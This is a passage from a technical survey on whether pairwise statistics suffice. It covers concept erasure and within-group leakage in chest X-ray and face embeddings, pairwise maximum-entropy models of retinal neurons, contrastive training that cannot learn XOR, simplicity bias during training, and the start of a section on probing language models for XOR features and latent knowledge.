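Several groups have tried to block nonlinear readers as well. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) argues that earlier nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees of complete erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) targets every kind of statistical dependence and tracks how much useful information is lost during erasure. Less is lost with more capable models, whose representations are better disentangled. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear reader without damaging the rest of the activation, unless the engineer knows in detail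 how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

### Hidden overall but readable within groups

Two variables can also have zero covariance across a whole dataset but a strong relation within parts of it, which a linear probe can detect if it is applied to each part separately. Suppose a model's activations contain its belief about a statement but not its reply, and the dataset balances honest and lying replies as in the lamp table. Across all replies, belief carries no information about lying. But among replies that assert the statement, the model is lying whenever it believes the statement is false, so a probe that reads belief finds every lie. Among replies that deny the statement, the same probe with its sign reversed finds every lie. An auditor who tested only the whole dataset would wrongly conclude that the activations are useless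 for catching lies.

He and colleagues show that hiding an attribute overall sometimes unavoidably conflicts with hiding it within groups. In their main example, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays (vectors computed by an image network) so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. But chest tubes treat pneumothorax, so the two often occur together.

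Let q be the share of X-rays that show pneumothorax. Among X-rays without and with pneumothorax, let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the shares that show a tube, μ₀ and μ₁ the mean embeddings, and c₀ and c₁ the covariances between the embedding and the tube label. Then

Cov(h, tube) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The first two terms are the covariance within each diagnosis, and the last is the covariance that arises because the diagnosis predicts the tube. Hiding the tube overall makes the left side zero, and hiding it within each diagnosis makes c₀ and c₁ zero. If the hospital does both, the last term must also be zero, so either tubes are equally common with and without pneumothorax, or the two diagnoses have the same mean embedding. In the second case, the covariance theorem implies that a linear probe can learn nothing about pneumothorax.

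In the hospital's data, about 88 percent of X-rays with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without. Suppose an eraser has hidden the tube overall, so that a linear score has the same average for X-rays with and without tubes. Suppose also that the score is still higher by d when pneumothorax is present, whether or not there is a tube. The tube itself must then lower the score by (0.88 − 0.11)d = 0.77d. An X-ray with both a tube and pneumothorax therefore scores on average only 0.23d above one with neither, which makes treated cases hard to detect.

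The conflict remains even when an eraser prevents every possible probe from recovering the attribute from the embedding. He and colleagues prove a version of the result for full statistical independence, and they use XOR to show that a leak can remain even when task and attribute are unrelated. If the hospital released only the state of the staircase lamp, nobody could infer the top switch's position from that alone, but anyone who also knew the bottom switch's position could.

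### Chest X-rays and faces

He and colleagues measured both effects with three image networks on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, and with four on the CelebA collection of celebrity faces. For the faces, they chose 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to hide, such as smiling and high cheekbones. As attackers, they trained logistic regression and a small neural network on erased embeddings and tested them on new people. Some attackers received only the embedding. Others also received the task label, and their AUROC counted only comparisons between images with the same task label.

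The table shows AUROCs for the main X-ray network. The last column is for TC-LEACE, a variant by He and colleagues that removes the covariance within each diagnosis and leaves the covariance that comes from the diagnosis itself. Unless the row names a method, each figure is for whichever attacker did better in validation, with a fallback rule where validation data were scarce.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
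|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tubes, all X-rays | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding tubes, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Finding tubes, same diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker can still detect tubes among X-rays with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, but the embeddings pass two common audits. In the first, a linear probe for tubes, trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. The second compares the attack on all X-rays with a prediction from the diagnosis alone. The attack reaches 0.804 and the diagnosis alone could give 0.886, so this audit does not detect the information about tubes that the embeddings add to the diagnosis.

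That figure combines several sources of leakage. More than half of the attacker's advantage over chance disappears when the attacker is limited to logistic regression, so much of the leak is nonlinear. Some of the remainder is estimation error, because an eraser fitted on some patients works less well on others. To check this, He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same embeddings it was meant to protect. Logistic regression then reached 0.564 among X-rays without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. With TC-LEACE the figures were 0.502 and 0.483, close to chance. The linear leak that the equation predicts therefore exists, but it is modest in this case.

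On the face data, a linear probe again scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, while attackers given the task label averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the network. After LEACE, more than 91 percent of the original advantage over chance remained. But neural-network attackers without the task label did about as well, and the gap between the overall and within-group figures averaged only 0.003. The audit's chance-level result was misleading here mainly because the probe was linear and was tested on the fitting data. Grouping mattered more for attributes closely related to the task. With the CLIP network, logistic regression given the task label scored 0.579 across all pairs and 0.619 in the most strongly related third.

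LEACE also reduced performance where the derivation predicts. The linear pneumothorax probe lost 0.176 of AUROC, and 73 percent of that loss came from comparisons between X-rays with a tube and X-rays without one. The neural network lost only 0.021. TC-LEACE reduced the linear loss to 0.042 with about the same leakage within each diagnosis, but it looks like the worse eraser when leakage is measured overall, at 0.857 against 0.804. Its advantage depends on a strong association. Across all 85 face pairs, most of them weakly related, the reduction in loss was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

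One defence made tubes easier to detect among X-rays with the same diagnosis. It subtracts the average difference between X-rays with and without tubes from each embedding, but part of that difference is due to the diagnosis. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, it therefore subtracts too much, and the excess reveals who has a tube. The neural network's within-diagnosis AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with unprotected embeddings.

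Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found a similar loss of accuracy in photographs of birds, where 95 percent of the training images show a land bird on land or a water bird on water. They measured accuracy at telling the two kinds of bird apart in whichever combination of bird and background fared worst. Hiding the background with LEACE reduced this accuracy from 57 to 14 percent, but in a set of tweets the same measure rose from 39 to 50 percent. When Pont and Garth used a small network to disentangle bird from background before applying LEACE, the bird figure was 74 percent. The equation above implies that, because a linear probe can still tell the birds apart, the background must remain linearly readable within at least one kind of bird in the training data.

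## When pairs were enough: neurons and other measured systems

A pairwise summary misses an XOR dependence completely, but this matters little in practice if real systems contain few such dependences. The best-known evidence that pairwise correlations can be enough comes from the retina.

Schneidman and colleagues recorded 40 ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain, while a salamander retina responded to films of natural scenes. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond bins and marked each cell as firing or silent in each bin. Correlations between pairs of cells were mostly weak, with 90 percent between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet ten of the 40 cells fired in the same bin several times a minute, while a model that treated the cells as independent predicted that this would happen once every three weeks.

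They then fitted the pairwise maximum-entropy model to 250 groups of ten cells and measured how much of the total correlation it captured:

share captured = (H₁ − H₂) / (H₁ − H)

where H is the true entropy, H₁ is the entropy of the independent model and H₂ is the entropy of the pairwise model. The share is 0 for the staircase lamp and 1 for AND. For the retinal cells it averaged about 90 percent. The model predicted the rates of common firing patterns to within 10 percent, and it would typically take thousands of observations to tell its predictions from the real activity. Guinea pig retinas gave similar results, and for cortical cells grown in a dish the share was over 95 percent. Many weak pairwise relations can therefore add up to strong collective behaviour, with little left for higher-order interactions to explain.

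Schneidman and colleagues also extrapolated to larger groups. Total correlation grew with the square of the number of cells. If that continued, it would equal the sum of the cells' separate entropies at about 200 cells, and the network would freeze into a single state. Since real retinas don't freeze, the team concluded that networks of this size must at least be strongly ordered.

### Why small groups almost always fit

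Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, objected that a good fit to a small group is nearly guaranteed. Their error measure compares two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

Δ = D(true, pairwise) / D(true, independent)

Δ is 0 if the pairwise model is perfect and 1 if the model is no better than assuming independence. For the maximum-entropy model, Δ is 1 minus the share captured, so the retina result corresponds to a Δ of about 0.1.

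Let N be the number of cells and p the average probability that a cell fires in a given bin. When Np is much smaller than 1, Roudi and colleagues show that

D(true, independent) ≈ a N(N − 1) p²

D(true, pairwise) ≈ b N(N − 1)(N − 2) p³

Δ ≈ (b/a)(N − 2) p

where a and b depend on the correlations among pairs and triples, but not on N or p. The independent model first goes wrong when two cells fire together, which has a probability of the order of p². The pairwise model gets those cases right and first goes wrong when three fire together, which has a probability of the order of p³. If firing is rare enough, triples hardly ever occur, and the pairwise model looks good whatever the network is doing.

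The crossover comes at about N = 1/p. Well below it, Δ is small and grows in proportion to N − 2 for almost any distribution, so it gives no information about larger groups. In the retina experiment, Np was about 0.35, which puts the crossover near 29 cells, almost three times the size of the groups. The extrapolation to 200 cells also fails because, if the trend continued, the joint entropy would start to fall as cells were added, and a group of cells cannot have lower joint entropy than a smaller group within it.

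A researcher can also improve the fit just by using shorter bins. Halving the bin width roughly halves p and doubles the crossover size. But neighbouring bins then become strongly related, while these models treat each bin as independent of the one before.

Roudi and colleagues allow one exception. If each cell interacts only with a fixed number K of neighbours, Kp replaces Np and doesn't grow with the population, so a good fit to a small group may extend to a large one. *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models* (2009) describes one such case. Shlens and colleagues modelled up to 100 retinal cells using only adjacent pairs and obtained a Δ of 0.01 to 0.02. This is probably the strongest result in favour of pairs, although it was unclear whether it would hold for natural scenes, which can correlate distant cells.

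### What larger recordings showed

*Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013) tests the pairwise model on groups of up to 120 salamander cells responding to a natural film. With ten cells, the model accurately predicts how many fire at once. With 40, it misses the rare time bins in which many cells fire together, and with 100, its probability that every cell is silent is wrong by nearly a factor of three. A model that treats the cells as independent is wrong by many orders of magnitude, so pairs still explain most of the structure.

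Adding every three-way correlation among 100 cells would take about 160,000 numbers beyond the 5,050 in the pairwise summary. The same work instead adds the distribution of how many cells fire at once. This "K-pairwise" model needs only about 100 extra numbers, and by construction it matches the measured probability that no cell fires.

Three-way interactions can matter in small groups too. Hegade (2026), in *Higher-order interactions renormalize the thermodynamic signature of neural population codes*, added them to pairwise models of 8 to 20 cells from salamander and marmoset retinas. The models then predicted held-out data better at every size, with the largest improvement at 20 cells. The extra terms also changed the evidence on whether the retina operates near a critical point, a boundary between ordered and disordered behaviour. Some researchers infer that it does because the fitted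 model's specific heat, a measure of how widely the energies of its states vary, has a peak that grows as they add cells. With three-way terms, the peak grew 16 percent more slowly in the salamander recording and 55 percent faster in the marmoset one. With time bins half as long, the three-way terms lowered the marmoset peak instead of raising it.

Pairwise models are still widely used. *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (2026) applies them to 146 recordings, including 45 from mouse visual cortex that average about 10,500 cells each.

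### Good pairwise fits without pairwise interactions

A pairwise model can capture a high share of the correlation even when the underlying interactions aren't pairwise. The second staircase lamp was an XOR, but it copied the top switch. Any further lamp that is the XOR of two units that aren't copies of each other also copies an earlier unit, so the pairwise model misses only one XOR, however many there are. Merchan and Nemenman calculate that its error is 1/(N − 2) of the total correlation for N units. With ten units, the model captures 7 of the 8 bits, or 87.5 percent, which is close to the figure for the retina, even though this network consists entirely of XOR gates.

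Their simulations test whether this happens in less tidy networks. They generated about 800 random networks of 11 to 20 units with only three-way interactions, and more than 4,000 networks of 11 to 22 units with only four-way interactions. For each network, they compared the entropy per unit with the pairwise model's error per unit. When the entropy is close to its maximum of 1 bit per unit, almost any combination can occur, so there is little structure to miss. The error peaked at 0.25 to 0.3 bits when the entropy was between 0.5 and 0.6 bits. At an entropy of 0.25 bits, the error had fallen to 0.07 bits for three-way networks and 0.04 bits for four-way ones. A network of 20 units with that entropy still varies among about 2⁵ = 32 likely states.

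Pairwise models work better at low entropy because many strong constraints rule out most combinations, and in those that remain, units form clusters that change together. The rest of the network then has a fairly steady combined influence on any two units in a cluster, and this influence acts like an ordinary pairwise interaction between them. One network of 21 units with four-way interactions and about 2 bits of entropy split into two clusters whose members were almost perfect copies, and its pairwise error was less than 0.0001 bits per unit. Merchan and Nemenman doubt that this fully explains why pairwise models work for the retina, where correlations rarely exceed 0.2 and there are no such tight clusters.

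Another explanation is the kind of signal the cells receive. In *When Do Microcircuits Produce Beyond-Pairwise Correlations?*, Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2010) simulated three cells that each add a shared input to a private one and fire if the total crosses a threshold. The pairwise model's error never exceeded 0.019 bits when the shared input varied around a single typical level, but it reached 0.091 bits when the shared input jumped between two levels. The largest possible error for three cells that play identical roles is 1 bit, which occurs with XOR.

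The wiring was a poor guide to the size of the pairwise error. In one circuit, each of three on/off inputs goes to two of the three cells, and a cell fires when both of its inputs are on. If two cells fire, all three inputs must be on, so the third cell fires too. It is therefore impossible for exactly two cells to fire, and the pairwise error can exceed 0.5 bits even though no input reaches all three cells.

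Barreiro and colleagues then built a model from measurements of one type of primate ganglion cell. Even when the light over the whole retina flickered between two levels, the pairwise error stayed below 0.007 bits, because the retina's filtering blurred the two levels into a single broad range. In one simulation, changing the filter to prevent this blurring made the error six times as large. The stimulus also mattered in Hegade's recordings, where three-way terms made almost no difference with random flicker instead of natural films.

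### Enough for what?

Whether pairs are enough for a system has no single answer, according to Pérez-Reche. The answer depends on which simpler models are permitted, what they must reproduce (the target) and how much error is acceptable (the tolerance). In symbols, a model M* is reducible if some permitted model M satisfies

d(Φ(M), Φ(M*)) ≤ ε

where Φ picks out the target, d measures the difference and ε is the tolerance. The table applies this test to the lamp and the retina.

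| System | Permitted models | Target | Tolerance | Reducible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase lamp | Pairwise, original three variables | Joint distribution | Any error below 1 bit | No |
| Staircase lamp | Pairwise, with "both switches are up" added | Joint distribution | None | Yes |
| Ten retinal cells | Pairwise | Total correlation | About 10 percent | Yes, on average |
| 100 retinal cells | Pairwise | Probability that all are silent | A factor of two | No |
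| 100 retinal cells | K-pairwise | Probability that all are silent | None | Yes |

The second row works because an added variable absorbs the three-way interaction. In measured systems, omitting variables can also create such interactions. Pérez-Reche considers species that affect one another only by consuming the same resources. Every interaction in the full system is between one species and one resource, but if the resources recover quickly and an ecologist leaves them out of the equations, three-way terms appear among the species. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* notes that omissions also matter in human cortex, where pairwise models without inhibitory neurons, which suppress the activity of others, substantially overestimate how often excitatory neurons fire together.

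In ecology too, whether pairwise models are enough depends on what is being predicted. Pérez-Reche cites work in which flexible pairwise models fitted the changing abundance of species as accurately as higher-order ones, so one could not tell from those data whether the underlying mechanism was pairwise or higher-order. In forest plots, by contrast, higher-order terms improved predictions of tree growth and survival. For flocks of birds, *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) reports successful models that match only the correlations between near neighbours.

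### From neurons to AI systems

The crossover argument doesn't depend on biology, so it also applies to yes/no features of an AI system. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand, the crossover is at about 1,000 features. A pairwise model of 50 of them will probably fit well, but the fit will give no information about the full set. If the variables are instead statements that are each true half the time, the crossover is at two. A good pairwise fit is no longer guaranteed, so finding one would be evidence that the higher-order interactions are weak.

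The retina result transfers less well. A ganglion cell either fires or doesn't, whereas an analyst chooses which features of a network to list and how strongly each must be present to count as active. A lower threshold makes features count as active more often and moves the crossover, much as a longer time bin does for neurons. Adding or omitting a feature can also remove or create a higher-order interaction, so pairs may be enough for one analyst's list of features but not for another's.

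The usual measures of fit also give little weight to rare combinations, which may be the ones that matter most for safety. For the three safety checks that each miss 1 percent of harmful outputs, the pairwise model could underestimate the share that gets past all three by a factor of 100. Its Kullback–Leibler error would still be only about 0.001 bits per output, because that share is just one in 10,000.

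XOR can look like a simpler rule when some input combinations are rare. If the two staircase switches are almost never up together, the lamp behaves like an OR, and a weighted sum of the switches predicts it well. In *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, Safaai and Sabatini (2026) simulated an XOR-like response and fitted a model with no interactions between the inputs. With the same response rule, the model scored 0.86 when some input combinations were rare and 0.00 when all were equally common.

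They also reweighted recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, as if every input combination had been equally common. About half of the cases that had seemed free of interactions were no longer clearly free of them. They had selected cases where this was likely, so the figure is not an estimate for the brain as a whole. Reweighting cannot recover a combination that never occurs in the recording. With an AI system, researchers can often construct the missing inputs and run the model on them.

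## Training experiments in which only pairs are learned

Researchers can generate training data from a known rule, such as XOR, and then check exactly how much of the rule a network learns. A network may learn only pairwise relations because its training objective rewards nothing else, or because it has not trained long enough.

### An objective that adds up pairs

CLIP is a widely used model that learns to match images with captions by contrastive training. It works on batches of N images, each with its caption. One neural network, called an encoder, turns each image into a vector, and a second encoder does the same for captions. The score s(x, y) of an image x and a caption y is the dot product of their vectors: multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The model then has to pick each image's true caption out of the N in the batch, with the loss

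loss(x, y) = −average of log [ exp(s(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, yⱼ)/τ) ]

where τ is a scaling factor. A second term does the same for picking the image that belongs to each caption. The loss sets a lower bound on the mutual information between images and captions:

I(x; y) ≥ log N − loss(x, y)

If images and captions were independent, their mutual information would be zero, and the expected loss could not fall below log N. A model reaches this loss by giving every caption the same score.

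To include a third type of data, such as sound, developers often add up the losses for the three pairs. Each pair's expected loss depends only on that pair's joint distribution, so the expected total depends only on the three pairwise distributions. These are the same for XOR as for three independent coins, so any given set of encoders, however large, has the same expected total loss in both cases.

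In *Contrasting with Symile*, Saporta, Puli and colleagues (2024) trained three linear encoders with the pairwise CLIP objective on two fair coins, a and b, and a third variable, c = a XOR b. They then had the model predict b from a and c. Although a and c together determine b, the model was right 50 percent of the time, which is chance.

The way the model combines its scores is a further obstacle. It predicts b by adding the score of b with a to the score of b with c, so the advantage of b = 1 over b = 0 has the form f(a) + g(c). For XOR, this sum must be positive when a and c differ and negative when they match. No encoders can achieve this, for the same reason that no pairwise energy can represent XOR. A better objective would therefore not help unless the model also combined its scores differently.

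### Scoring three things at once

Saporta and colleagues propose a method called Symile, which changes both the score and the objective. The score of a triple is the sum over coordinates of a three-way product:

score(x, y, z) = Σ x_d y_d z_d

In training, the model has to pick the true triple from a batch of otherwise mismatched ones. This gives a lower bound on total correlation, which is 1 bit for XOR, rather than on the three pairwise mutual informations, which are all zero. A single coordinate is enough to solve the task. If the encoders map 0 to −1 and 1 to +1, the product of the three outputs is −1 when the XOR rule holds and +1 when it fails. Reversing the sign of one encoder's output then gives the correct triples the higher score.

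In a harder version, a and b are strings of five fair coin flips. In a fraction p of the examples, c is the XOR of a and b, position by position, and in the rest c is a copy of a. The model has to pick b out of all 32 possible strings, so chance accuracy is 1/32, or 3.1 percent. The best possible accuracy is (1 + 31p)/32, because a and c reveal b only in the XOR examples. Symile's accuracy rose from 3.2 percent at p = 0 to 100 percent at p = 1, while pairwise CLIP barely exceeded 3.1 percent at any p. When p is below 1, CLIP can learn a pairwise relation between a and c, but it doesn't help predict b.

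In *The More, the Merrier*, Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues (2025) repeated the five-bit test with small nonlinear networks as encoders, and pairwise CLIP stayed near 3 percent. They also tested two methods that score three vectors by their geometry, and their own method, ConFu (contrastive fusion). ConFu keeps the three pairwise losses and adds three more, each of which matches one type of data with a small network's combination of the other two.

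| Method | How it scores a triple | Result on the XOR task |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise CLIP | Sum of dot products | About 3% |
| TRIANGLE | Area of the triangle the vectors form | Under 15% |
| GRAM | Volume the vectors span | Under 15% |
| Symile | Three-way product | Perfect with vectors of 8 or more coordinates |
| ConFu | Dot product of one vector with a combination of the other two | Solved with 64 coordinates |

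TRIANGLE and GRAM failed even with 1,024 coordinates, so Koutoupis and colleagues attribute the failure to the form of the losses rather than a lack of capacity. Both methods use all three vectors, but only through their pairwise dot products. For vectors of length 1 with dot products r, s and q, the squared volume they span is 1 + 2rsq − r² − s² − q², the same expression that limits which three correlations can occur together. An objective can therefore involve three types of data at once and still be poor at learning XOR.

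### How much this costs on real data

Saporta and colleagues built a larger test from real recordings and photographs. Each example has a spoken sentence, a photograph and a line of text. The text has one word per language, each naming a different object, and the photograph shows the object named in the language of the recording. If the recording is in German and the text is "Hund_chair", for example, the photograph shows a dog. The text alone narrows 1,000 possible objects to a few, and identifying the right one requires both the text and the recording.

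| Languages | Limit without the recording | Pairwise CLIP | Symile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 47.3% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 18.7% | 91.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.4% | 88.2% |

Pairwise CLIP came close to the limit each time, so it had learned nearly everything the text reveals about the photograph but nothing about how the recording changes the answer. With two languages, Symile still reached 90.6 percent when only an eighth of the training examples were complete.

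That test was built to make the three-way dependence as strong as possible. Another test used data from 11,622 hospital admissions, which were not designed that way. Given a patient's electrocardiogram and blood tests from the first day, the model had to pick the patient's later chest X-ray from ten candidates. Symile was right 43.5 percent of the time and pairwise CLIP 38.7 percent, against 10 percent by chance. Most of the information that either model could use was therefore available from pairs.

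Saporta and colleagues say that Symile is guaranteed to match or beat CLIP unless only pairwise relations matter. That may hold for ideal encoders with unlimited data, but it did not hold in the tests by Koutoupis and colleagues. The table shows how accurately each method named digits and birds. The joint methods received both the picture and the sound, while pairwise CLIP received only the picture.

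| Task | Pairwise CLIP | Symile | ConFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded images of digits | 62.5% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
| 60 bird species | 69.0% | 60.2% | 71.4% |
| 100 bird species | 20.7% | 13.4% | 18.1% |

In the last row, the sound was nearly useless, with about 4 percent accuracy on its own, and adding it made both joint methods less accurate than the picture alone. Among the 60 species, ConFu needed both picture and sound to get the right answer on only about 5 percent of the examples. Even those examples may not involve anything like XOR, because two weak clues that favor the same answer can be enough together.

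*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from several types of data, explains why pairwise training often works. It assumes that each type of data contains everything relevant to the task, in which case matching them loses nothing. Wen, Li and colleagues also point out that if each labelled example contains only one type of data, and the examples with both types have no labels, then in general no training objective can recover the synergy between the two types. Such data give only the three pairwise distributions, which at best put bounds on the synergy. This matters for systems such as ImageBind, which matches images with each of five other types of data separately so that its developers don't need examples containing all six.

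### Simple statistics first

Pairwise CLIP would not learn XOR however long it trained. An ordinary image classifier isn't restricted to pairs, but it still relies on simple statistics early in training. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) showed this in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made artificial copies, called clones. For the simplest clone, they calculated the average of each pixel and the covariance of each pair of pixels within each class, then drew new images from a Gaussian distribution with those values. A Gaussian is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean and covariance, so it adds no higher-order structure. Image-generating networks produced two other, increasingly realistic clones.

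They then trained the same network, from the same starting weights, on the real photographs and on each clone, and tested every version on real photographs. For about the first 50 training steps (updates of the weights), the network trained on Gaussian noise was as accurate as the one trained on photographs. The networks trained on the two more realistic clones matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The order was the same when they started with a network already trained on a much larger set of images, so the order doesn't depend on starting from random weights.

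"Second-order" here means something slightly different from "pairwise" in the lamp table, because a separate covariance for each class involves three variables (two pixels and a label). In the XOR table, the covariance of the two switches is positive when the lamp is off and negative when it is on, and a Gaussian clone would preserve that difference. These experiments therefore show that classifiers early in training don't yet use relations among three or more inputs, but not that they fail to use an XOR between two inputs and the label.

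Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the procedure in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, training on real images and testing on artificial ones. In one test, they edited images of one class, such as aeroplanes, as little as possible to give them the pixel means and covariances of another class, such as birds. A network that relies on those statistics should classify the edited images as birds. After 1,024 steps, one type of network assigned over 40 percent of the edited images to the new class, against the 10 percent expected from random guessing, but this effect faded later in training. Accuracy on images generated only from the low-order statistics also rose and then fell, often to below chance, so the networks came to depend on structure that those images lack.

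Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found the same order of learning in an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. For about the first 1,000 steps, the network removed noise from real images no better than from Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. There are no class labels, so this Gaussian clone is a pairwise summary in the strict sense.

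They also prove how much longer higher-order relations can take to learn, using a very simple network and artificial data with d coordinates. The data look like noise except along two hidden directions. One has unusually high variance, which is visible in the covariances. The other has normal variance but an unusual shape, which first appears in fourth-order statistics. Up to logarithmic factors, the network needs about d examples to find the first direction and at least about d³ to find the second. With 100 coordinates, that means hundreds of examples for the first and a million for the second. But if the hidden quantities behind the two directions are correlated, the second also takes only about d examples, because the pairwise signal leads the network towards it. A higher-order relation is therefore hardest to learn when, as with XOR, the pairwise correlations contain no information about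 it.

### Words, pairs of words and longer combinations

For text, Belrose and colleagues used n-grams, sequences of n consecutive tokens. A unigram model captures only how common each token is, and a bigram model also captures which tokens tend to follow which. The researchers proved that n-gram frequencies correspond exactly to the means, covariances and higher moments of text when each token is written as a vector. They then generated text from unigram and bigram models and measured how well Pythia predicted it. Pythia is a family of language models with copies saved throughout training.

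The Pythia models' loss on this artificial text reached a low point after 64 to 256 steps, rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again. The rise suggests that the models had stopped predicting like unigram and bigram models. The later fall appears to have happened because the models had learned to identify the kind of text from the earlier part of a passage. In the largest model, predictions of bigram text improved over the course of a passage only after step 8,000.

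*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) extended this to 1,418 saved models of three designs. In all three, the models' predictions correlated most strongly first with word frequency, then with bigrams, and then with longer n-grams, up to five words, the longest tested. Larger models moved further away from the short n-grams as training went on.

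The length of an n-gram is an imperfect measure of order, though, because it limits both the number of words that interact and the distance between them. A bigram leaves out pairs of words that are far apart, while a trigram can contain an XOR of three neighbouring words. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) separate number from distance in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. Transformers, the usual design for language models, combine words through attention layers, which give each word in a passage a weight. Rende and colleagues built a simplified version in which the weights depend only on the words' positions and the network squares its values between layers. With n layers, it can represent interactions among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens at any distance, so the limit is two tokens with one layer, three with two layers and five with three.

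The first test used artificial sequences generated from four-way interactions alone. A one-layer network never did better than the best pairwise approximation. A three-layer network's loss levelled off first at that of the best pairwise model, then at that of the best three-way model, before the network finally learned the four-way rule. Its last layer changed first because it acts on the tokens directly and can learn pairwise relations by itself. The earlier layers affect the output only through the last one, so they receive almost no training signal while that layer's weights are small.

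For real language, Rende and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained simplified networks with two, four and six layers on the collection, then used these networks to rewrite stories. This produced clones of the dataset limited to interactions among 3, 9 and 33 tokens. The three-token clone contains phrases like "He was very hungry lion the with not could play". They then trained a standard transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories. Its loss on the three-token clone barely changed after 10,000 steps, and its loss on the nine-token clone levelled off after 30,000. On the 33-token clone, its loss was still falling at 100,000 steps. A small model that predicts the next word levelled off on the low-order clones within 500 steps and kept improving on the others. Since the simplest clone already included three-way interactions, the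 experiments with real text don't show when the models began learning interactions beyond pairs. Rende and colleagues also caution that their sampling method may have left traces of the original stories in the clones.

### What next-word prediction rewards

Next-word training, unlike the pairwise CLIP objective, gives a language model some reward for learning XOR whenever a text depends on it, but the reward may be tiny. Knowing the rule saves 1 bit each time a text gives both switch positions and then states whether the lamp is on. If that happens once in a million tokens, learning the rule lowers the average loss by a millionth of a bit per token, much less than learning almost anything else would.

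It is therefore unclear whether models learn simple statistics first because they are simple. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, suggests that networks may just learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, tend to be ones low-order statistics describe well. Barez and colleagues note that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence on such questions, but that researchers rarely make them at a realistic scale because of the cost.

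*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) trains image classifiers on images edited with an extension of LEACE. The edit gives every class the same pixel means and covariances, so only higher-order statistics distinguish the classes. In some cases the networks eventually reached a lower loss than on the original images, because the edit had added information about the class to the higher-order statistics. Networks can thus learn from higher-order statistics without help from means and covariances, although these networks needed many passes through the data.

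Early reliance on pairs might also cause errors that persist through training. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 types of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence. For 24 types, the model favoured the incorrect sentences early in training and still did so at the end. Manna and colleagues suspect that bigrams are responsible for some of these errors. In one type, the incorrect sentences begin with common combinations such as "What is", while the correct ones begin with "What" and a noun. They attribute other errors to odd sentences or arbitrary choices of verb in the test. Their model was less accurate than a simple 5-gram model, so these results are weak evidence about large language models.

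In the models that Michaelov and colleagues studied, word frequency, n-grams and similarity of meaning to the preceding words together explain up to 98 percent of the variation in the models' word probabilities. The models may still have learned much else, because rare cases have almost no effect on this figure.

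## Whether language models represent XOR combinations of features

In January 2024, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks found that linear probes could read XORs of seemingly unrelated features from a language model almost perfectly. The result was surprising because computing an XOR that rarely matters in text barely helps a model predict the next word. Marks had expected the opposite, and ran the experiments to settle an argument about how to find out what a model believes without labelled examples.

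### Searching for truth without labels

Labels run out when a model knows things that people cannot check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies only on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. CCS turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and collects the model's activation for each. A linear probe then estimates the probability that each version is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

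(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could output 0.5 every time.

A probe could satisfy both terms just by detecting whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. Both groups then have the same mean, so by the covariance theorem linear probes can't detect the last word.

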